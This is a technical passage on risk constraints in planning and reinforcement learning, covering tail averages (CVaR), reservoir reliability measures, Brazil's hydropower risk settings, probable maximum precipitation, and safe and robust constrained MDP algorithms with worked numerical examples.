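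The operator uses the forecast to prevent every flood, but the objective doesn't include flood damage. If each flood would do $100 million of damage and the objective included it, the forecast would cut the average yearly cost from $5 million to $1 million, so it would be worth $4 million a year. The operator could also avoid the paradox by applying the 10% limit to the average over all forecasts. Then the forecast could not worsen the objective, because the operator could ignore it and let the town flood even when a flood was certain.

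Charnes and Cooper disputed Blau's reasoning in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), and the argument lasted over a decade. One proposed repair gave the decision-maker a utility function. *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* (1987) objected that this changed the problem and so did not refute examples like Blau's.

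### Which part of the objection survives

Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, restated the main objection to probabilistic limits, which is that a planner who knows a constraint has a 1% chance of failing still needs to know whether failure would be an inconvenience or a disaster. He was harsher about limits on averages, which he thought generally ridiculous for the safety of a structure and acceptable mainly where ups and downs can even out over a long period.

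Andrieu, Cohen and Vázquez-Abad (2007), in *Stochastic Programming with Probability Constraints*, explain when a probability limit does not need to count severity. They call a power company's failure to meet demand a quantitative failure, because the size and duration of the shortfall matter, and they recommend a penalty or a limit on its size. They call exceeding a fatal pressure a qualitative failure, because the amount of excess makes no difference and only the probability of crossing the threshold matters. In that case they see no meaning in averaging pressures above the fatal level.

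By that standard, the objection is strong for water shortages and most floods, but weak for an earth dam that would collapse if water ran over the top, because the tenth centimetre of overflow adds little to the harm of the first. The 1981 verdict that the method is deficient in general is too broad.

Pricing recourse is difficult because someone has to supply the price. Trucked water has one, but a ruined ecosystem or an evacuated town does not. In *Reliability, Resiliency, and Vulnerability Criteria For Water Resource System Performance Evaluation*, Hashimoto, Stedinger and Loucks (1982) doubted, as Datta and Houck did, that one utility function could reflect all the groups with influence over a public decision. They proposed describing failures more fully and letting people judge for themselves.

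### Reliability, resilience and vulnerability

Hashimoto and colleagues divide a reservoir's possible results into a satisfactory set $S$ and a failure set $F$. If $X_t$ is the result in period $t$, their three measures are

$$\text{reliability} = \mathbb{P}(X_t \in S)$$

$$\text{resilience} = \frac{\mathbb{P}(X_t \in S,\ X_{t+1} \in F)}{\mathbb{P}(X_t \in F)}$$

$$\text{vulnerability} = \sum_{j \in F} s_j e_j$$

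Reliability is the share of periods without a failure. Resilience is one divided by the average length of a failure, because the numerator is the rate at which failures begin. For vulnerability, $s_j$ is the severity of result $j$, and $e_j$ is the probability that $j$ is the worst result in a run of consecutive failures. The sum is therefore the average severity of the worst result in each run.

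Consider a ten-year record of shortages, in millions of cubic metres.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the ten years have no shortage, so reliability is 60%. The four bad years form two runs with an average length of two years, so resilience is 0.5. The worst shortages in the two runs are 6 and 20, and vulnerability is their average, 13. If the same total of 40 had come as four separate one-year shortages of 10, reliability would still be 60%, but resilience would be 1 and vulnerability 10.

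Resilience and vulnerability can improve when the record gets worse. Adding a shortage of 1 in year 9 lowers reliability to 50%, but it also raises the number of runs to three, so resilience rises to 0.6. Vulnerability drops to 9 because the mild failure is averaged with the severe ones. A limit on vulnerability alone therefore favors policies that fail slightly and often.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the measures on a small irrigation reservoir with a capacity of 40 million cubic metres and a summer target $T$ of 45 million. If the release $R$ fell short of the target, the loss was

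$$\left(\frac{T-R}{T}\right)^{\beta}$$

They used dynamic programming to find the policy with the lowest expected loss for each of several exponents $\beta$, then simulated each policy for 10,000 years. With an exponent of zero, every failure has a loss of 1 whatever its size, so the resulting policy maximises reliability. Larger exponents penalise large shortages more heavily. The last column below shows the average shortage divided by the share of years with a failure.

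| Exponent | Reliability | Average shortage, all years | Average shortage in a failed year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 6.6% of target | about 94% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 3.2% | about 29% |
| 1 | 87% | 2.5% | about 19% |
| 2 | 62% | 3.5% | about 9% |
| 5 | 19% | 9.1% | about 11% |

The most reliable policy had by far the worst failures. When it could not meet the whole target, it released as little water as possible and saved the rest to avoid a failure the next year. A farmer could receive nothing in a summer when the reservoir held most of what the farm needed. Raising the exponent from zero to one lowered reliability by six percentage points and cut the average shortage by more than 60%. An exponent of 5 led to deliberate shortages in most years to guard against larger ones. Hashimoto and colleagues thought realistic policies probably had exponents between 1 and 2.

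They also pointed out that efforts to prevent failures can make the remaining ones worse. Levees that stop small floods encourage people to build behind them, so a large flood causes greater losses. Past some point, flood warnings or insurance may do more good than raising the levee further.

### Averaging the worst cases

A tail average is the mean over a fixed share of the worst cases, so additional mild failures cannot lower it. In the ten-year record, the mean shortage in the worst two years is 15, with or without the extra shortage in year 9.

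Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, made this measure practical to optimise. A planner does not know where the worst share of outcomes begins until the decision is made, and the decision depends on the tail average. Their solution was to treat the starting point $\nu$ as one more unknown. With $N$ sampled scenarios, a decision $x$ and a cost $C_i(x)$ in scenario $i$, the tail average over the worst share $q$ is at most $d$ if some $\nu$ and $u_i$ satisfy

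$$\nu + \frac{1}{qN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i \le d, \qquad u_i \ge C_i(x) - \nu, \qquad u_i \ge 0$$

Suppose the five highest costs among 100 scenarios are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the rest are zero. The average of the worst 5% is 30. Setting $\nu$ to 10 makes the left side 10 + (10 + 20 + 30 + 40)/5 = 30, while setting it to 20 gives 32. A poor choice of $\nu$ can only overstate the tail average, so it cannot make a decision that breaks the limit appear to meet it. If each cost is linear in the decision, the whole problem is a linear program.

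The limit is also convex whenever the cost in each scenario is convex in the decision, so a blend of two acceptable decisions is acceptable. Probability limits often lack this property. Suppose a town can buy 100 units of water from either of two suppliers, and each fails independently in 4% of years. If the town must avoid any shortage in at least 95% of years, it can use either supplier alone but can't buy half from each, because at least one would fail in 7.8% of years. The tail average over the worst 5% of years is 51.6 units of shortage with the split and 80 with a single supplier. The tail average is the better guide if the town can live through a shortage of 50 units; otherwise, the probability limit is better.

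Andrieu and colleagues show that a probability limit can stall an algorithm that improves a decision step by step. In their example, the algorithm must choose a number as close as possible to 1 that has at least a 70% probability of staying below a random level. The level is normally distributed with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the best choice is about −2.05. If the algorithm starts at 1, its choice is almost certain to exceed the level, and a small move barely changes that probability. The slope of the probability there is about $10^{-195}$, so the decision hardly moves even as the algorithm keeps raising the penalty on violations.

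A tail average gives a usable direction for adjusting the chosen number from any starting point. In this problem, lowering the number by one unit lowers its average excess over the random level in the worst 30% of cases by one unit. Requiring that average to be at most zero leads to a choice of −2.12, with only about a 12% chance of a violation, although the original limit allowed 30%.

In general, if the average of the worst 5% of costs is at most $c$, the cost exceeds $c$ in at most 5% of cases, and usually in fewer. Planners therefore use limits on tail averages as safe, though usually stricter, substitutes for probability limits. *Aggregator of Electric Vehicles Bidding in Nordic FCR-D Markets* (2024) uses this substitution to make a power-market problem linear, but notes that the bidder might find the extra caution unnecessary. *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling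 for Chance-Constrained Programming* (2026) aims to reduce the extra caution by scaling individual scenarios.

Andrieu and colleagues also object that the physical threshold disappears from the formulation. For a pressure vessel, a tail-average constraint limits the mean of the worst pressures, not how often they exceed the bursting point. Integrated chance constraints keep the threshold $c$ and cap the expected excess over it, $\mathbb{E}[\max(C-c,0)]$. In *Integrated chance constraints*, Klein Haneveld and van der Vlerk showed that these limits are also convex when there are finitely many scenarios, and related them to tail averages and recourse.

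A tail average is still an average, so a limit on it allows a very large loss in a small enough part of the tail. Estimating the average from a sample makes this worse. For example, a loss of 10,000 that occurs once in 10,000 episodes adds 100 to the true average of the worst 1%. A sample of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no such loss, and the estimate then omits that 100. If the sample contains one, that loss adds 1,000 to the estimate.

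### Risk aversion in Brazil's hydropower system

Brazil has used tail averages on a national scale since September 2013. Each month, its planners decide whether to burn fuel in thermal power stations or draw down the reservoirs and rely on rain to refill them. Two official programs, NEWAVE for the medium term and DECOMP for the short term, make this calculation and help to set electricity prices. Both originally minimised expected cost. CPAMP's *Desenvolvimento, implementação e testes de validação das metodologias* (2013), a report by the commission that reviews these programs, explains that severe droughts affected the policy only through their contribution to the average, so protection against them was not guaranteed.

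The authorities had already tried other remedies. After electricity rationing in 2000 and 2001, they adopted a curve of safe storage levels, with a penalty for falling below it. A fixed penalty could raise marginal costs sharply in many situations, so from 2004 NEWAVE used a penalty that it adjusted during the calculation. The adjusted penalty was too weak to prompt enough thermal generation. From 2007 a government committee could order additional thermal plants to run, but the market price did not include their cost. The extra generation left more water in the reservoirs, which lowered later prices and weakened the incentive to prepare for drought, and CPAMP warned of a vicious circle.

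In 2013 CPAMP tested two replacements inside the programs. One required enough stored energy to reach a target level under a specified sequence of inflows. The other, which Brazil adopted, gave the tail average a weight $w$ in the objective:

$$\min\ (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[C] + w\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C)$$

NEWAVE uses dynamic programming on a sample of storage levels. For each level, it combines the costs under several possible inflows into an estimate of how much future cost each unit of stored water would save. The risk-averse version gives more weight in this estimate to the inflows that lead to the highest costs. This raises the estimated value of stored water, so the program starts thermal plants earlier, even when average conditions would not require them.

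The formula multiplies a scenario's weight by $1-w+w/q$ if the scenario is in the worst share and by $1-w$ otherwise. The ratio of the first factor to the second shows how much each official setting increases the weight of the worst scenarios relative to the others.

| In use from | Worst share $q$ | Weight $w$ | Weight of a bad scenario relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 50% | 25% | 1.7 |
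| May 2017 | 50% | 40% | 2.3 |
| Setting in force in January 2026 | 15% | 40% | 5.4 |

The first setting was very mild, since half of all scenarios counted as "worst". Abraceel, an association of energy traders, noted in its comments to a public consultation that the commission had agreed on the second setting.

The official tests of 2013, *Testes de validação SAR e CVaR*, measured the cost of this protection by comparing a base case with five settings of the two methods, using data for a 2012 energy auction. The expected cost of thermal generation rose by 1.72 to 4.42 reais for each real by which the expected cost of power shortages changed. When a policy already minimises expected cost, any further protection must cost more on average than it saves, so a ratio above one is normal. Whether a ratio of 4 is too high depends on how much worse a severe shortage is than its assigned cost.

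The two parameters are still difficult to choose. *Aplicação do CVaR no Planejamento da Operação do Sistema Interligado Nacional*, a study of the 2021 drought, proposed more cautious values and found that they made the model respond more strongly to unfavourable conditions.

The latest review, *Avaliação do nível de aversão ao risco nos modelos computacionais* (2026), compares the parameters with a physical standard, an official storage curve. The technical committee for operation planning and prices (CT PMO/PLD) simulated 2026 with inflows at 60% and 80% of the long-term average, starting from reservoir levels like those of January 2021, which were low, or January 2025, which were healthier. The committee kept the worst share at 15%, varied the weight from 30% to 50%, and checked whether the programs would schedule as much thermal generation as the curve required. The lowest weight that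 met this target was 35%, so the existing 40% is somewhat more cautious than the curve requires. The government had until 20 May 2026 to choose the parameters for 2027.

The same review found that a pair of parameters does not carry over from one model to another. Brazil's energy planning agency uses a worst share of 25% and a weight of 35% in a version of NEWAVE that combines reservoirs into large groups. In the grid operator's more detailed version, a worst share of 15% and a weight of 40% produced the most similar behavior.

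The objective sets no maximum for the tail average, so none of these pairs is a safety limit in the strict sense. The programs also penalize storage below a minimum level, which ranges from 20% to 30% of capacity depending on the region. Brazil does cap tail averages when it plans new capacity. According to the government's *Critério de suprimento FAQ*, unserved energy in the worst 1% of cases may average at most 5%, and the marginal cost of electricity in the worst 10% may average at most 800 reais per megawatt-hour.

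Such a cap restores the penalty on shortages that the critics of 1981 wanted. If the Lagrange multiplier on the cap is $\mu$, each unit of shortage beyond $\nu$ incurs an additional penalty of $\mu/q$ in the objective. The optimisation determines this penalty from the amount of shortage the planner chooses to tolerate in bad years. *Representing CVaR Risk Aversion Constraints on Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming* (Costa Júnior, 2013) used this kind of equivalence to turn tail limits into piecewise-linear penalties on energy shortages, with an algorithm to calculate the size of the penalty and where it starts.

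### Tail averages in reinforcement learning

Chow and colleagues applied the same formula to learning agents in 2015, using algorithms that adjust the policy, the starting point $\nu$ and the Lagrange multiplier together. They proved that the algorithms converge to locally optimal policies, and tested them on a problem of when to stop and accept a price and on an online marketing task. The guarantee is only local because an agent's expected cost is rarely a convex function of its neural network's parameters, whereas a reservoir planner's cost may be linear in the releases.

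For a policy with parameters $\theta$, the gradient of the tail average is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The program estimates the tail gradient from a batch of episodes and uses it to make the actions in high-cost episodes less likely. Any episode whose cost is below $\nu$ has a weight of zero, so in a batch of 1,000 episodes with a 1% tail, about ten contribute, whereas an expected-cost gradient can use all 1,000. If the contributions vary by similar amounts in the two cases, the tail gradient is about ten times as noisy, and matching the precision of the expected-cost gradient would take 100,000 episodes.

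The estimate also uses only the ten costliest episodes. An agent that narrowly avoids a crash by braking early has a low-cost episode, so the estimate does not directly credit the braking. If the batch contains no crash, the update only reduces the highest of the moderate costs, and may make a crash more likely without any sign of it. When a crash does appear, it can dominate the update, and every action in that episode becomes less likely, including the harmless ones.

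Worst-case soft actor-critic, which Yang, Simão and colleagues published in 2021, avoids discarding most of the data. Despite its name, it limits a tail average. One neural network estimates the mean $m$ of the future cost and another its standard deviation $\sigma$, and the program learns both from all its experience. If costs follow a normal distribution, the tail average is

$$m + \frac{\varphi(z_q)}{q}\,\sigma$$

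where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $z_q$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $q$. For the worst 1%, the multiplier on $\sigma$ is about 2.7. In tests on simulated robots, the method controlled risk better than methods that limited only the expected cost.

Assuming that costs are normally distributed is least safe when failures are rare and large. Policy B in the opening comparison loses 100 units in 0.1% of episodes, but the formula gives an average loss of about 11 for the worst 0.1% instead of 100. The developers later offered a version that learns the quantiles of the cost directly, without assuming a particular distribution. It can represent a long tail, but learning the tail's length still requires high-cost episodes in the training data.

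## Worst-case limits

A limit on a tail average still permits an enormous loss if it is rare enough, but a worst-case limit forbids any such loss caused by an event in the set the planner has chosen. "Worst" can have three meanings, and each leaves out different events.

| Meaning of "worst" | At a reservoir | For a learning agent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst event anyone has recorded or imagined | The driest month on record | The most damaging known attack | Anything worse |
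| The worst member of an uncertainty set | Any weekly inflow within a stated range | Any transition probabilities close to an estimate | Inflows or models outside the set |
| The worst trajectory that a model allows | Any inflow sequence with a non-zero probability | Any episode with a non-zero probability | Events that the model treats as impossible |

### A drought assembled from the driest months

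The Vesdre reservoir near Eupen, in eastern Belgium, holds up to 25 million cubic metres and mainly supplies drinking water. Its operators keep the lake above a curve of minimum levels, which engineers derived in the 1980s. They took the lowest inflow on record for each calendar month, combined the twelve into one imaginary year, and calculated how much stored water would maintain the supply through two such years. *Comparison Between Robust and Stochastic Optimisation for Long-term Reservoir Management Under Uncertainty* (Cuvelier, Archambeau and colleagues) reports that the operator considers two years of supply guaranteed, but that this claim has no confidence level.

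A year as dry as the assembled drought is extremely unlikely, but individual months may well be drier than the ones in it. If the record covers 20 years and the months are independent, the chance that every month of a given year is drier than its own record is about $10^{-16}$, while the chance that at least one month in the next two years is drier than its record is about 68%. Real dry months tend to follow one another, so a whole year of them is more likely than this calculation suggests, though the method doesn't estimate how much more likely.

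Cuvelier and colleagues recalculated the rule curve in two ways, using daily flows from 1995 to 2014. The first method used sequences of past years. For each sequence, a linear program found the lowest storage levels that would maintain the supply, and the new curve was the highest of these levels at each time of year. Some sequences were consecutive years from the record, and others joined years in any combination, so two severe droughts from different decades could occur back to back.

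The second method used an interval set, which gives each week $t$ its own range of possible inflows:

$$U = \{\,q : \underline{q}_t \le q_t \le \overline{q}_t \ \text{for every week } t\,\}$$

Less inflow is always worse for the water supply, so the worst member of this set has the lowest permitted inflow in every week. The planner can therefore solve an ordinary linear program with one known sequence of inflows. Cuvelier and colleagues set the ranges at various confidence levels and found usable curves from 95% to 98.5%. They found none at 99% or above, because the lowest inflows then added up to too little water.

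Matching the old rule to the closest interval-based curve gives it a confidence level of roughly 97.5%. The same method gives 96.5% for the curve from successive years and 98% for the curve from all combinations of years.

These percentages describe the width of the weekly inflow ranges, not how often the supply would fail. The plan assumes that inflow stays at the bottom of its range for two years, so the lack of a solution at 99% does not mean that the supply has a 1% chance of failing. If 1.25% of weeks fell below the range, independently of each other, the chance of at least one such week in two years would be 73%. But one such week would not empty the reservoir, and 104 in a row would be extraordinarily unlikely. The true reliability could therefore be far above 97.5%, unless droughts are very persistent or the ranges are wrong. Cuvelier and colleagues call their calculation of the ranges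 crude.

At some times of year, every new curve was below the old one, so the operator could probably release more water for hydropower. For about a third of the year, the curve from one of the new methods was slightly above the old one.

Choosing the worst event by hand can also lead to mistakes. In one analysis, nine of 22 two-year sequences determined the whole curve. These nine had a higher average inflow than the other 13 (0.98 million cubic metres a day against 0.86 million), but their driest months were drier (0.42 million against 0.49 million). A planner who picked the years with the lowest total flow would have missed some of the nine.

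### Limiting how much can go wrong at once

An interval set is pessimistic because it lets every week be as bad as possible. A budgeted set, a form that Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim popularised in 2004, also limits the total amount of bad luck. If $\bar q_t$ is the expected inflow and $\hat q_t$ the largest shortfall in week $t$, the set contains the inflows

$$q_t = \bar q_t - z_t\,\hat q_t, \qquad 0 \le z_t \le 1, \qquad \sum_t z_t \le \Gamma$$

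The budget $\Gamma$ is the number of weeks in which inflow can take the lowest value in its interval. With a budget of zero, every week has its expected inflow, and with a budget equal to the number of weeks, every week can have its lowest inflow, which is the worst case of the interval set.

Suppose expected inflow equals demand every week, and actual inflow can differ from it by at most 1 unit. To survive two years at the bottom of the range, a reservoir must start with 104 units in reserve. With a budget of 31, it needs only 31. If the weekly differences are independent and average zero, and the reservoir can store any surplus, a standard probability bound puts the chance of ever exhausting this reserve at

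$$e^{-\Gamma^2/(2 \times 104)} = e^{-31^2/208} \approx 1\%$$

The budget therefore cuts the reserve by 70% and still gives 99% reliability over the two years. This saving depends on the weeks being independent, because dry weeks then tend to be mixed with wet ones. If a drought held inflow at its minimum for 40 weeks, the reserve would run out after 31. A planner who expects long droughts needs a larger budget, or one that counts dry seasons instead of dry weeks.

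### The largest possible storm

Dam designers must determine the largest flood that a dam has to withstand. According to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), American engineers have for more than 75 years designed high-hazard structures for the flood that would follow the probable maximum precipitation (PMP), the greatest depth of rain considered physically possible at a site. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams and 50 nuclear power plants.

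Hydrologists usually estimate PMP by taking the largest recorded storms, increasing their rainfall to match the most moisture the air could have held, and treating them as if they had occurred at the site. For example, if a storm dropped 500 millimetres of rain from air with 80% of the greatest possible moisture, the adjusted figure is 625 millimetres. Berkeley Lab's *National Academies Consensus Report* (2024) dates the use of storm measurements for this purpose to the early 1900s.

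The probable maximum precipitation (PMP) method assumes that rainfall has a physical upper limit. According to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, the National Academies found little scientific basis for such a limit. Some storms have exceeded earlier PMP estimates. The National Academies still describe PMP as a successful engineering standard. A dam designed for a very large storm can be well protected even if a larger storm is possible.

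Under the National Academies' proposed definition, PMP would be a depth of rain with an extremely low probability of being exceeded during a specified climate period. The period is specified because the probability changes with the climate. Under the old definition, the official expectation was that rain would never exceed the PMP. The new definition would replace this worst-case limit with a probability limit, so someone has to decide how low the probability should be. If it were one in 100,000 a year at each of 16,000 dams, and no storm affected two dams, rain would exceed the design depth at some dam about once every six years on average. Most of those dams might survive because of other safety margins.

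The U.S. Code's *Improving probable maximum precipitation estimates* calls for a plan to update the estimates by 2030, within six years of the report, and at least every ten years after that. Each update must consider how rainfall statistics change over time. In *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation*, a briefing on the study, committee chair Smith recommends improving the present estimates first and eventually calculating PMP from weather and climate models.

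NOAA has begun this work. Its *Modernizing PMP DRAFT Partnership Engagement Strategy* (2025) set out how it would involve other organisations. In *Learning from the past*, NOAA announced the first version of a library of historic extreme storms and acknowledged that the estimates in use are decades old. The agency held a public workshop in August 2026, and the project's leader, Mahoney (2026), then reported on the project's progress in *Project Updates*.

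### A safety budget for a learning agent

A designer who knows which transitions are possible can require a learning agent to stay within its limit in every episode. As the agent with two actions showed, this requires a count of the damage so far. Wachi and colleagues trace recent work on such limits to Sootla and colleagues, who published two papers on them in 2022. With a discount factor $\gamma$ and a cost $c_t$ at step $t$, the requirement is

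$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d\Big) = 1$$

The program adds the remaining budget $b_t$ to the state. It starts at $b_0 = d$ and changes according to

$$b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

If costs are never negative, the episode meets the limit exactly when the budget never falls below zero. Dividing by $\gamma$ rescales the remaining budget for the next step, when each unit of cost counts for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unused budget of 10 grows to 27 after 100 steps, so the agent could then incur a cost of 27 in a single step without breaking the limit of 10.

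One way to train such an agent is to replace its reward with a large penalty once the budget is negative and use an ordinary learning algorithm. A finite penalty does not fully enforce the limit. If the penalty is 1,000 and an action adds 0.2 to the reward but has a one-in-10,000 chance of overspending the budget, the expected penalty is 0.1, so the agent does better by taking the risk. Guaranteeing the limit requires ruling the action out, which is possible only if it is known that the action can lead to an overspend.

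### Filtering unsafe actions

An action filter checks each proposed action and replaces any that could lead to an unavoidable failure. Suppose a reservoir can hold 1,000 units and release at most 100 a day. Ordinary inflow is at most 100 a day, but one flood a season may bring up to 150 a day for at most three days. During the flood, the reservoir can gain 50 units a day even with the gates fully open, so it needs 150 units of free space beforehand.

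Before the flood, the filter therefore keeps storage at or below 850. If today turns out to be the first day of the flood, the lake must still have 100 units free tonight for the other two days. With storage $s$ and release $r$, this means

$$s + 150 - r \le 900, \quad\text{or}\quad r \ge s - 750$$

If the lake holds 800 units, the filter leaves a proposed release of 70 unchanged and raises a proposed release of 20 to the minimum, 50. Like the release under the linear decision rule, this minimum is storage minus a constant, but the operator or learning program may choose any release above it.

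The filter needs a region from which a safe action always exists under every permitted disturbance. Checking that the lake won't overflow tomorrow is not enough, because a lake at 950 units is not yet overflowing, but if the flood began then, no release could prevent an overflow. For a robot or other agent, finding such a region requires accurate measurements of the state, a model of what each action does, a bound on disturbances and a reliable fallback, such as braking. The guarantee fails if any of these is wrong. In the reservoir example, a flood that lasted a fourth day could overtop the dam. Including four-day floods among the permitted disturbances would lower the permitted storage from 850 to 800 units.

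Wachi and colleagues relate per-step limits of this kind to control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a system away from danger. If $h(s)$ is the safety margin in state $s$, a common requirement is

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t)$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, a drone 10 metres from a wall must stay at least 8 metres away after the next step and at least 6.4 metres away after the following one. It can approach the wall but has to slow down as it gets closer. Wachi and colleagues also mention shielding, which builds the filter from a rule written in formal logic.

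A filter also complicates learning, because some actions in an episode come from the fallback instead of the policy. A program that treats every action as the policy's will estimate the wrong gradient. *SafeExplorer* (2026) derives a gradient for such mixed episodes and compares the method with two algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes, which were given a limit of 0.05 expected falls per episode. In the settings where the agent needed intervention, neither algorithm found a policy within that limit, although one may exist.

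*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents on 11 simulated locomotion tasks against an opponent that disturbs them, either to make them break a safety limit or to stop them making progress. The paper compares its proposed method, JointSAC, with a least-restrictive filter, which intervenes only when it must, and with three algorithms that limit expected cost. JointSAC trained stably, with costs per episode close to zero. An active opponent is a harder test than random noise, but a stronger opponent might find a disturbance that this one missed.

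### When the model itself is uncertain

A robust constrained Markov decision process (robust CMDP) has an uncertainty set $U$ of transition models. In its usual form, the policy must have the best worst-case reward among those that keep expected cost within the limit under every model:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P \in U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P \in U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[C] \le d$$

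The model that gives the lowest reward may not be the one that gives the highest cost. A delivery robot might earn the least reward if its wheels grip poorly and it has to repeat journeys, but cause the most damage if they grip well and it travels fast.

The shape of the set determines whether the problem can be solved. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the version without constraints, explains that dynamic programming needs a rectangular set. In the simplest kind of rectangular set, the worst transition probabilities for one state and action do not restrict those for any other. The interval set at Eupen has a similar structure, because a dry week in March does not rule out a dry week in April. The budgeted set lacks this structure because it links the weeks.

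Suppose a river follows either a wet or a dry model all year, but the operator does not know which. A rectangular set that contains both models also contains one in which the river turns dry whenever the reservoir is low and wet whenever it is high, which no real river does. The planner accepts the extra pessimism because a rectangular set makes it possible to calculate the worst future from each storage level separately.

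The distance measure used to define the set around the estimated model matters just as much. Suppose the estimated model gives an accident zero probability. If the set contains all models within a total variation distance of 0.01, which allows up to 1% of the probability to move to other outcomes, the accident may have a probability of up to 1%. If the set uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, the probability stays at zero however large the set is. A policy can therefore be robust to every model in a very large set and still have no protection against an event absent from the training data.

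### Why Lagrange multipliers can fail

In an ordinary CMDP, the right penalty weight on the constrained cost gives the best achievable reward. Ma and colleagues used a two-state example to show that this can fail in a robust CMDP. The agent could be a machine that earns 1 unit for each step in production but must spend enough time in maintenance. Each attempt to move from production to maintenance succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%, and the machine returns to production after one step there. The worst case for reward is 75%, because the machine then leaves production more often, while the worst case for maintenance is 25%.

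With a discount factor of 0.5, let $v$ be the discounted maintenance time that a policy guarantees. If the policy depends only on the current state, its worst-case reward is

$$2 - \frac{3v}{1+v}$$

The first bit of maintenance reduces reward more than the same amount added later. A policy that sometimes attempts maintenance therefore does worse than a lottery, held once at the start, that chooses between always and never attempting it. If the machine must guarantee $v = 0.1$, the best policy based on the current state earns 1.727, while the lottery earns 1.755. The Lagrangian calculation also gives 1.755. Whatever weight it puts on maintenance, it selects one of the two extremes and never the best policy based on the current state, just as the loop at the imaginary dam never selected the middle rule.

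The difference here is only about 0.03. Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22, but they calculate it for a requirement of $v = 1$, and no policy in their example can guarantee more than 2/9. The example supports their claim that a gap can exist but not the size they give.

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) describes a second problem, which can occur even when the Lagrange multiplier is right. A gradient-based algorithm adds the objective's gradient under its worst model to the constraint's gradient under a different worst model, and the two can cancel at a bad policy. In the paper's two-model example, a change that improves the objective under one model worsens the constraint value under the other, so the algorithm stops even though a much better policy exists further away.

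### The epigraph form and its failed guarantee

Kitamura and colleagues proposed to avoid adding the gradients. They treat the objective as a cost to minimise and turn it into one more limit, with a threshold $y$. The algorithm then searches for the lowest threshold that a policy can meet along with all the safety limits:

1. Set $y$ to the middle of the range of possible costs.
2. Look for a policy that makes the largest violation of any limit, including the one on the objective, as small as possible. At each update, follow the gradient of whichever limit the policy violates most.
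3. If the largest violation is zero or less, continue with the lower half of the range. Otherwise, continue with the upper half.

Twenty rounds narrow the range by a factor of about a million. In tests on randomly generated problems with five safety limits, the algorithm quickly found policies that met the limits at a low cost. Lagrangian methods failed to find any acceptable policy in some robust settings.

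The paper also claimed a proof that the algorithm always finds a nearly optimal policy, but according to an erratum, this main result is incorrect. The error is in step 2. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that descent can get stuck even without safety limits, in a problem with three states, two actions and two models. The worst-case cost is 0.1 for always taking the first action and 0.505 for always taking the second. Any small change from the second policy raises the worst-case cost, so an algorithm that starts there and takes small steps stays close to it.

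The 2026 paper proves that finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard even with a rectangular set, and so is deciding whether any policy meets the limits. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can do either efficiently in every case. Some cases may still be easy, which would fit the good results in the 2024 tests.

The 2026 paper also shows that descent does work if each policy has a single worst transition model, or if one of the policy's worst models gives the highest future cost for every state and action at once. In either case, the descent directions for different models cannot conflict. Without safety limits, problems with the simplest kind of rectangular set meet the second condition, but a robust CMDP may meet neither. Even when the guarantee holds, the bound on the number of updates contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{36}$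 for a discount factor of 0.99.

### Weaker guarantees and small experiments

Other recent work proves weaker guarantees. Ma and colleagues avoid Lagrange multipliers in their algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization. When the policy violates a safety limit under the worst model for that limit, the algorithm updates the policy to reduce the violation. When the policy violates none, the algorithm records the worst-case reward and tries not to fall below it. They prove that the policy approaches the best one up to an error that grows with the size of the uncertainty set, so the guarantee is weaker when the designer knows less about the environment. They added this error to their result after a discussion during peer review.

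In one experiment, an agent had to reach a target on a grid of 24 squares without hitting obstacles. Its moves always worked as intended in training, but it could slip during testing. The robust algorithm learned a longer path that stayed safe in the worst case, while the non-robust version took the shortest path and risked breaking the limit.

Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, add the remaining safety budget to the state. They prove that a policy based only on the original state can be suboptimal even with a rectangular set, because the best last action may depend on how much of the requirement the agent has already met. If the policy tracks this, one must also specify when nature chooses the model. In one of their examples, a policy meets its limit if nature picks one model before the episode but violates it if nature can switch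 models in response to what has happened, which is the case they guard against.

Their algorithm permits an action only if every state that could follow still leaves a way to meet the limit. They avoid the hard problem by replacing the limit on worst-case expected cost with a stricter one on every trajectory. They promise a reward close to that of the best policy under the stricter limit, not the best under the original one. If the uncertainty set uses total variation distance, the algorithm must treat every state as a possible successor of every other.

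The number of simulated transitions they need grows in proportion to

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H^5}{\epsilon^2}$$

for $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and an error of $\epsilon$. With 100 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and an error of 1 unit, this is $10^{13}$, before constants and logarithms.

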